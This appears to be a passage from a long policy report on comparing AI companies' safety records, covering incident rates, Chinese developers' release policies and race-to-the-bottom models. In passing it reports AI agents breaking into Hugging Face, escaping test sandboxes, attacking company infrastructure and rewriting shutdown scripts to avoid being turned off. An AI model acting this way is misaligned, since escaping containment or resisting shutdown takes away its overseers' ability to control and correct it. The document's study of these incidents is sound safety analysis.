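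Google DeepMind's staff have complained too. In 2024 about 200 of them signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military organisations, because they thought the contracts violated Google's AI principles. Google kept the contracts despite its published policy, and later dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, as part of an industry-wide retreat from bans on military use.

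### Meta

In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. The state's attorney general had brought the case over child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it would appeal. Unlike the claims in the Raine and Gavalas lawsuits, the verdict came from a jury that heard evidence from both sides. But the case concerns social networks, so it is better evidence about Meta's honesty when safety and growth conflict than about its AI models.

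Meta has also tried to silence a critic. When Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a memoir about the company in 2025, Meta invoked a non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving. An arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting the book, which Meta calls false. OpenAI and Anthropic had also asked some departing staff to sign such agreements, but both backed away from them in 2024 after former employees and others objected. A company that enforces such agreements will probably look better than it is, because fewer people will describe what went wrong there.

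### Why raw counts mislead

Ranking companies by number of incidents would put Anthropic and OpenAI near the bottom, almost the reverse of the ratings. That comparison is distorted, mainly because the highest-rated companies also run some of the most capable models and disclose more. A weak model couldn't have broken into Hugging Face however badly its developer had trained it, and a company that never reads its agents' transcripts won't find any break-ins to report.

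Incident counts also depend on how many tests developers run. Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of troubling behaviour by the two companies' models. Most had caused no known harm, and in some tests the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even low rates produce large totals. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 could complete its task only by escaping its test environment, and it tried to do so in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

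A fairer comparison divides the number of incidents by how much the company's agents do, then adjusts for the share of incidents the company finds and discloses. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents disclosed | 30 | 6 |
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Disclosed incidents per million runs | 30 | 60 |
| Share of incidents found and disclosed | 60% | 10% |
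| Estimated true number of incidents | 50 | 60 |
| Estimated incidents per million runs | 50 | 600 |

A reported 30 incidents and B reported 6, so A looks five times as bad by raw count. But A had ten times as many runs, so B looks twice as bad per run. A disclosed 60% of its incidents and B disclosed 10%, which puts the actual totals at 50 and 60. After both adjustments, B's agents fail twelve times as often as A's.

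The last step depends on what share of its incidents each company finds and discloses, which nobody knows. B discloses twice as many incidents per run as A, so B's true rate is higher unless it finds and discloses at least twice as large a share. If A disclosed 30% of its incidents and B disclosed 90%, A would have about 100 incidents per million runs and B about 67, and A would be the worse company again. Someone who already trusts A can easily choose shares that make it look better than B.

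Dividing incidents by exposure can also understate a company's responsibility for harm. The rate per run is a good measure of how careful a company is, but the harm to the public depends on the total. If A ran its agents twenty times as much with the same incident rate, it would have 1,000 incidents a year instead of 50. A also chose to run that many agents, and to make them capable enough to do damage.

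Outside investigators could supply better estimates of the missing numbers. In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made these deployments hard to shut down. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies. Google and Meta therefore shouldn't be credited with having no problems merely because fewer of theirs have made headlines.

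But METR's pilot was not designed to compare companies. Each participant could withdraw silently before approving any of its information for publication, and could redact or anonymise whatever it didn't want published. METR also admits that it tried not to invite comparisons on safety, and that its need for good working relationships influenced its judgement. These concessions are understandable as a way to get access at all, but they mean that the people who have seen the most evidence about which company is safer have largely avoided saying so. METR now wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, which would at least make the counts more comparable.

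### Where the companies differ most

The public evidence is too poor to rank the companies by how often failures occur. The severity of failures doesn't follow the ratings. Families have sued both OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots, and the worst reported harm involves a military customer of the top-rated company. In each of these cases, how much the AI contributed is still disputed or unknown.

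The companies differ most in how they respond to problems. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI interrupted valuable training, and Anthropic published evidence against its own first account. X's first substantial step on Grok's images was to limit them to paying users, and Meta went to an arbitrator to silence a former employee. These differences roughly match the ratings, which put Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of Meta and xAI. Google is harder to place because it has mostly responded to the lawsuits by defending itself in court.

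Some of that agreement is to be expected, because companies score higher on the index for disclosure and good governance, which also lead to better responses. The record also doesn't settle the order of the top two, since Anthropic was more open with METR but OpenAI was the one that paused.

A good response also matters less as the stakes rise. Hugging Face could contain the intrusion, and OpenAI then had time to stop training and rebuild its defences. If a much more capable system escaped and its developer took a week to notice, the developer might not be able to respond at all. For that kind of accident, the failure rate matters far more than how well a company responds, and it is the part of the record that outsiders know least about.

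## Whether Chinese developers should be judged as one group

Outsiders know even less about failures at Chinese developers than at American ones, and commentators often just assume that "the Chinese labs" are all careless. This blanket verdict on a smaller group is justified only if the companies behave alike and if being Chinese has something to do with how they behave.

Some people group Chinese developers together for a separate reason. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems challenge American national security, and notes that the Communist Party considers AI essential to its military and to political control. This argument is about who might use the models, so it could be right even if all seven companies tested them carefully.

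### What Chinese companies disclose

The best evidence for the group verdict is a review by SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. Nine models had a result at or before launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure at all.

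The count probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. It treats every release alike, so a developer that published tests for its flagship but not for twenty smaller versions would score below 5%. It also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests. Even allowing for this, the nine companies published only nine results at launch in nearly six years, an average of one each, which is poor. The combined figure doesn't show whether one company publishes regularly while others never do.

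A company that publishes nothing may still have run tests. Digitimes relayed a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of its frontier risks. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which she said publish risk reports partly to support their fundraising. If she is right, some of the American lead in disclosure reflects investor incentives rather than more careful testing.

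### What the state requires

Chinese law also partly explains why Chinese developers publish little about safety. Rules from 2023 require a company to assess the security of any generative AI service that is open to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion, and to file the service with regulators. By April 2025 the registry held 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms, according to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The public can see which services were approved but little of what the companies filed.

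Government-linked testers also disclose little about individual models. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and rated nine of them medium-risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's safety test reports mostly leave out the models' names, so customers can't use the reports to choose a safer model.

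An index built on public documents therefore gives Chinese companies no credit for work that only a regulator sees. This undercount is probably smaller for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones, because most of the risks in the technical standard for these services concern content, such as political material and discrimination. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the state began work in July 2026 on a new safety benchmark to address concerns including data leaks and hallucinations. Z.ai and Alibaba each got their best grade, a C-, in the *AI Safety Index* section on current harms, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F.

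The Future of Life Institute gives Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek little credit for obeying the law. It attributes their ratings largely to China's regulatory environment, and says that relying entirely on government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety.

People who think private companies are unfit to manage catastrophic risk on their own authority cannot easily make that criticism, because a company that defers to the state is doing what they ask, at least in form. But deference improves safety only if the rules are good, and the Chinese state has so far required little of developers on the largest risks. If Beijing set strict limits on loss of control and enforced them, obeying those limits would do more for safety than most voluntary frameworks.

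There are signs that the Chinese state might restrict its developers' most advanced models. In September 2026, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to AI's biological risks, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. But the state had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 with open weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials didn't consider the risk from those models unacceptable.

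### Different answers to the same problem

Chinese companies differ in how they handle dangerous models. Since August 2026, several have had to decide what to do with a model that was unusually good at hacking, and they have made different choices.

In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

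Z.ai's two-week delay was short compared with the roughly four months that Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also points out that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Once Z.ai publishes the weights, the delay protects only people who used that time to fix their software.

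Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, October 2026). The company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments, while trying to keep the model's general programming ability. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the changes.

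The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The filtering reduced the new model's gain over that score by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48, so Moonshot still published a model that was far better at hacking than its last one.

But the method suits open weights. Someone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, though they would have to find the material to teach it a technique it never learned. Moonshot also gave up some performance on a skill that many customers want for defence.

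MiniMax, another Chinese developer, restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and said it would provide them separately to a few Chinese research institutions, as the state-run Global Times reported in Ma (2026), *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. MiniMax also disclosed that M4 had shown it could escape from a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. Companies don't usually publicize such behavior, although doing so can also promote a model by showing how capable it is.

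The state may have prompted some of this caution. About a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware. But all these companies face the same government, so pressure from Beijing can't explain why they chose differently. Their models also differ in how often they comply with dangerous requests. In Arena's test, a MiniMax model complied about five times as often as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

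Chinese developers also differ in openness. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The Institute considers it more transparent than its Chinese peers and says it has some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. It credits Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' misaligned tendencies than those peers do. It found no such strengths at DeepSeek, which had no published safety framework when the Institute's index closed in June.

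### DeepSeek's release policy

That changed on 3 December 2026, when DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with other companies' models and assigns it a tier, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

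| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", risk mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval and documented evidence of a safety margin below the red lines |

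DeepSeek approves open-weight releases separately from its online service, and tests them without the filters that protect the service. On paper, its ethics committee also has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the committee must approve any open-weight release of an L2 or L3 model, while OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's recommendations. However, 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee's members come from the company's own teams, including management, product and operations, with outside experts invited only when necessary. 刘 also doubts that AI companies will enforce such promises when they conflict with profit.

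The tiers also have a weakness that resembles a competitor-contingent clause. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is slightly better at hacking than any existing open-weight model, so it falls into L2. If Moonshot then publishes an even better one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the standard evaluation, though it is no safer. DeepSeek could reply that an attacker gains little from the second-best open model, which is true as long as the best one is already available. But the rule lets the least careful open-weight developer determine how much scrutiny everyone else's models get.

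The red lines are meant to be the fixed part of the policy. DeepSeek takes their categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory also publishes its own tests of frontier risks, such as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. But *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Outsiders may therefore never learn how close a model came to a red line.

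The tiers could miss a model's inclination to misbehave. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area. That would probably put it in L1, but in 40% of the relevant cases, the model without guardrails rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off. The tier wouldn't reflect this, though the standard evaluation might catch it, because DeepSeek acknowledges that inclination matters as well as ability.

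The 40% figure is uncertain because the model often recognised that it was in a shutdown test, and it might behave better or worse when it thinks the situation is real. DeepSeek paid for the work, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no veto over the findings. Almost no company in the index gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, so this arrangement counts in DeepSeek's favour despite its F grade.

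### Open weights matter more than nationality

Chan observes in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* that Chinese companies dominate open-weight AI. This makes it easy to blame nationality for the effects of releasing model weights openly.

In Concordia AI's tests, the same DeepSeek model rewrote shutdown scripts in 12% of cases with guardrails and 40% without them. When testers attacked it with jailbreaks that they adapted as they went, guardrails raised its safety score by 18 to 47 points out of 100, with the largest gain on biology. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the test. Both versions use the same Chinese model, so the difference between them comes entirely from how people run it.

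A company that sells access to a closed model can add a filter or ban an abusive customer. If a company releases the weights, people can run the model outside its service, where the company can do neither, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore recommends opening a model only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated effectively.

Losing that control matters most for misuse by outsiders, such as a biological or cyber attack, and much less for a system that escapes while its developer is still training or testing it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI, which had not released them in any form. Open weights can also help defenders. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 in its response to that attack.

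Mistral's ranking casts doubt on explanations based on region. The European Union has some of the strictest AI rules in the world, but its leading AI company came last in the index, behind all three Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it. Mistral may have lost some marks by not answering the survey, but DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer it either. The three companies with an F come from the United States, China and Europe, and the Institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one".

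Openness doesn't explain everything either. xAI keeps its newest models closed and still got an F, while Inkling 2 Small, an American open-weight model, had the lowest compliance rate in Arena's test. A government worried about bioterrorism would learn more from whether a company publishes its weights than from where it is based, but it would still have to test the model.

### Who gains from warnings about China

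American companies have a commercial reason to stress the dangers of Chinese models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the companies' warnings come as cheaper open-weight models from China threaten their market lead. If lawmakers restricted those models, some of their users would presumably switch to OpenAI or Anthropic.

The US government isn't a neutral judge either. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. In 2025 the Center found security and censorship risks in DeepSeek's models, as MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* reported. It found that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models.

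But people with no stake in American sales have found similar problems. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese safety group found DeepSeek's latest model safer than earlier versions but still able to disable software meant to shut it down. Z.ai and Moonshot also delayed or weakened their own products because of the danger, which they would hardly have done if American rivals had invented it. So the American companies could be right about the risk even if they are self-interested.

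American companies' commercial interest matters more when they recommend a remedy. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Silicon Valley argued over whether to ban Chinese open models (Feng 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). A ban would protect American companies from competition at home, but attackers abroad could still download the models. It would also treat Moonshot, which removed hacking data from its training, the same as a Chinese company that had taken no precautions.

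A rule for every open-weight model above a set level of danger would be fairer, since it would cover Mistral, Meta and Google's Gemma too. It would still favour companies that keep their best models closed, so lawmakers' evidence about the danger would need to come from testers who don't sell models.

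## How competition limits the caution of the most careful company

Precautions take time, and rivals affect how much time a company can spend on them. Many people fear a race to the bottom, in which competition leads every company to reduce its safety efforts. If they are right, a company with a good safety record today may be unable to maintain it, however sincere its staff are.

### The race model

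The best-known mathematical model of this process, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

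A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival's safe win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up has two options:

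- **Stay behind.** The leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- **Undercut.** To overtake, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ.

The runner-up has no reason to undercut if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

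With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can keep a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is 0.4 and the lead is the same, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The runner-up then stays behind because its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it does and just under 0.3 if it overtakes.

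The leader is no more capable in the second case than in the first. The e in this formula is the runner-up's enmity, which is easy to miss because Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. So even a leader who would be happy to see a rival succeed faces the same limit.

Suppose the runner-up's enmity is 0.4 and the leader starts at a safety level of 0.8. The runner-up can overtake with a safety level just under 0.6, and prefers to, because staying behind is worth only 0.48. The leader can retake first place at just under 0.8, which is much safer than letting the runner-up win, so it lowers its safety slightly. The runner-up responds, and both keep cutting safety until the leader reaches 0.5. Every cut the leader makes is better than letting a less careful rival win. Jacob Coxon described similar reasoning at Anthropic.

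If the leader could irrevocably commit to total safety, the runner-up would overtake it with a safety level of just under 0.8. The chance of disaster would be about 20% instead of 50%, so with only two teams, a selfless leader should make that commitment even though it would lose the race. But if a third team were only 0.02 behind the runner-up, those two would race each other, and the winner's safety level could be no higher than 0.05. So whether a careful company does good by staying in the race depends partly on how close together its rivals are.

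### Changing the lead or the enmity

A longer lead gives the leader more room for caution. Anthropic will have little room if its lead is as short as CA23 predicted.

More competitors tend to shorten the lead. If the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives an average disaster risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. These figures show the direction of the effect and aren't forecasts. Using a different model, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

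Companies can also try to lower enmity. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). If OpenAI were the runner-up and kept that promise, its enmity would be close to zero and the leader could choose total safety. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough.

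Felstead hopes working together would reduce hostility between the companies. They could test each other's models, share incident reports, and agree to pause if a model crossed a safety threshold. American competition law may discourage such cooperation, because regulators could treat an agreement to pause as an agreement to restrict output. Felstead therefore wants Congress or regulators to say which kinds of safety cooperation are legal.

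### When customers reward safety

Armstrong and colleagues leave out customers and regulators, who might punish a careless company. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that people find out a team was careless and refuse its products.

Suppose two careful teams would split a market equally. If one of them ignores safety, it works twice as fast and takes two thirds of the market, but it gets nothing if it is found out. With a 25% chance of exposure, it expects three quarters of two thirds, which is one half, so it gains nothing by being careless. (This ignores the cost of the precautions, which would make carelessness somewhat more attractive.)

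Exposure works best for faults that customers can see. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of the break-ins by its own model, so customers could hardly have punished the company for it sooner.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that buy AI, such as a travel agency whose reputation suffers when its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. These businesses will pay for safer AI, and competition among them generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may still invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its spending. In this analysis, a legal minimum raises safety investment, though a very strict one might drive the developer out of the market.

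Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The exclusion matters because a travel agency suffers when its chatbot gives bad advice, but most victims of a biological attack would have had no dealings with the developer whose model helped the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms to third parties, and that delaying a release for testing may lose a company customers to less cautious rivals. So demand for safety probably does more to prevent ordinary errors than catastrophes.

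Competition can also lead a firm to delay its product so that it can learn from a rival's experience, according to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026). But if being first brings a large advantage, firms release too early. Waiting to learn from a rival's mistake is also a poor strategy if that mistake could be catastrophic.

How much competition limits caution also depends on whom a disaster harms. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that a disaster harms only the careless team, which gives every team a selfish reason for caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave under a similar rule in a two-player game. Unsafe moves paid more and advanced a player faster, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players who fell behind chose unsafe moves more often. This fits the idea that a leader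 has most to fear from a runner-up who expects to lose, although the players had much less at stake than the head of an AI company.

### When companies can respond to each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once. Real companies can slow down, watch what their rivals do, and speed up again.

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use this exchange to introduce a model of two firms that share the risk of a disaster. If the risk is high compared with the profits from going further, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. But if each thinks the other is likely to keep going whatever happens,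 neither stops and disaster is certain.

A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms face danger when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that research. They race when the danger is low. When it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because a disaster would end both firms' profits and each would rather slow down. At levels in between, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do.

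This is the most hopeful result for people who think that differences between companies matter. In the middle range, a company with a good record of keeping its promises could persuade a rival that slowing down is safe. But the rival also has to recognize how dangerous the situation is, because an executive who puts the chance of disaster near zero will race even when the true risk is high.

The models differ on whether transparency makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of capabilities makes it more dangerous. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities and averages 67% if both teams know all of them. In the later model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to slow down together, because a firm can build a lead in secret before its rival can respond. The later model is probably a better guide to today's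 companies, which release new AI systems every few months and can change their plans in between.

### How much one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what happens if only one company slows down. In this model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each lab gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

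| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% each | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the other two | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% each | 6% |

The lone lab reduces the risk by 18 percentage points, about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Its rivals also slow down somewhat, though under other assumptions about the prize they could speed up slightly. So this model supports the claim that caution works far better when it binds everyone, but not the claim that one company's caution is useless.

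Gan's percentages are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%, which falls to about 4% under the common rule. The model leaves out the money that labs earn from customers along the way.

Better safety work at every lab doesn't remove the pressure to race. When Gan raises the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% at all three labs, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster. Gan therefore doesn't expect much slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed.

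The race would also slow if every lab immediately published what it learned about making AI more capable, because none could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, and foreign rivals could use the findings too. Such openness could also make misuse harder to prevent.

### How separate risks add up

In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality several companies run powerful systems at once, and each adds some risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that all the companies get through a year safely is the product of their separate chances of doing so. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 minus that product:

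total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first company's annual risk, p₂ the second's, and so on. As an invented example, suppose five careful companies each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a careless sixth has a 5% chance.

| | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies at 0.1%, one at 5% | 5.5% | 43% |
| Five perfect companies, one at 5% | 5.0% | 40% |
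| All six companies at 0.1% | 0.6% | 6% |

Bringing the sixth company up to the standard of the five careful ones would remove almost nine tenths of the total annual risk, while making those five perfect would barely reduce it. A regulator who judged all six alike would miss this. But customers who chose the safest company would hardly be any safer themselves, because a disaster at the sixth would harm them too.

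The least careful company accounts for most of the total risk only if its own risk is much higher than the others'. If all six companies had a 1% risk, the total would be 5.9%, and eliminating the risk from any one of them would reduce it to 4.9%. The case for a common rule would then be stronger, because each company would contribute equally to the total.

The risks may not be independent, because the companies use similar methods and sometimes the same outside testers. This hardly matters in the first example, where the total must lie between the largest single risk, 5%, and the sum of all six, 5.5%. But with six risks of 1%, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

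The calculation also assumes that one company's risk stays the same when another changes its behaviour. The race models give reasons to doubt this. A careless company might become more careless if it starts losing, or slow down if its rivals do.

### The weakest link

The sixth company matters most in this example because it has the most risk to remove. The other companies' precautions still help a little, though they might not help at all against some dangers.

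Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes three ways in which people's separate efforts can combine to protect a community. Protection may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort (the weakest link) or on the largest (the best shot). Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link, a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall. If the sea gets over the lowest section, it floods the whole island, so raising the other sections achieves nothing.

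Misuse is largely a weakest-link risk, meaning its size depends mainly on the least careful company. Someone Claude refuses can try another model, and FAR.AI's tests found some that were far easier to misuse. An attacker may give up or get caught before finding the weakest model, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* refers to the weakest group of frontier models that an attacker can reach. In a 1985 correction to the original article, Hirshleifer allows for such in-between cases, in which the smallest contributions count most but others also count.

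On the island, a resident has no reason to build a high wall if a neighbour builds a low one. An AI company could use the same reasoning to defend a competitor-contingent clause, which lets it relax a safeguard that its rivals lack. If Grok will help an attacker anyway, strict safeguards on Claude may seem to inconvenience biologists without stopping the attacker.

That argument works only if the weaker model can give the same help. If Claude can solve a problem in weapons design that Grok can't, then Claude's safeguards still protect people, whatever xAI does. Those safeguards become much less useful once a poorly protected model catches up. Safeguards at the leading company can therefore delay misuse, but how long they do so depends on the rest of the industry.

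Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest links, because people are less likely to neglect a shared defence when everyone's effort is essential. But a company with weak safeguards has much less reason to improve voluntarily than a resident who builds a low flood wall, because the resident floods their own house, while most of the harm from the company's safeguards falls on other people.

Brooks points out that a nervous resident could build a wall around their own land and ignore the neighbour. Some defences against AI misuse work like this. A business that fixes the flaws in its software is safer from hackers, whichever model they use. It is much harder for one person, or even one country, to defend against a pandemic.

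For misuse, judging companies individually is most useful for finding those with the worst safeguards. A good judgement on Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't show that the public is safe, so claim (c), that the companies together form an unsafe system, can be true even if some of them are excellent. But claim (c) doesn't require judging them all unfit. A minimum standard for every sufficiently capable model would leave the careful companies almost unaffected and force the others to improve.

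### The strongest model

The risk of losing control of AI may depend most on the company with the strongest model. In *Racing to Ruin*, the chance of disaster depends only on how far the leading firm has advanced, not on how close its rival is. If this is right, Mistral's F matters less for now than Anthropic's D+ in existential safety, because a weak system can't escape human control however careless its developer is.

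This makes it very important to judge the leading company individually, but that judgement has to cover the company's situation as well as its character. In the race model, a sincere leader with a short lead and a hostile runner-up will take large risks. A regulator who inspected only the leader's staff, tests and safety framework would miss the size of its lead and the hostility of the runner-up, which help determine how careful it can be. Another company can also take the lead, so a favourable judgement of today's leader may soon be about a company that is no longer ahead.

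Gan instead assumes that every lab adds to the risk of losing control. Less advanced labs then matter too, and the total risk behaves more as it does in the example with six companies.

The two assumptions are easier to reconcile when considered over time. Suppose a careful leader safely builds a system capable of escaping, and a careless company reaches the same level a year later. The danger may have passed if the leader has used that year to develop defences that protect everyone, or if governments have used it to restrain the other companies. Otherwise, the careless company faces the same danger with worse precautions. Loss of control then becomes a weakest-link risk as well, and the leader's caution has only delayed it by a year.

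## Whether safety practice has moved down or up since 2023

The race models leave open whether competition makes companies more careful or less. The companies' promises and practices since 2023 give some evidence of which has happened.

The gap between careful and careless companies should narrow in either a race to the bottom or a race to the top. The careful companies lower their standards in the first, while in the second the careless ones raise theirs, either by copying the careful companies or because lawmakers turn those companies' habits into rules. Companies could also withdraw their promises while improving the safeguards on the models they sell. Keeping a promise to pause could make a company lose its place at the frontier at some unknown date, whereas the price of a better filter is fairly predictable, so a company could easily give up the promise and still pay for the filter.

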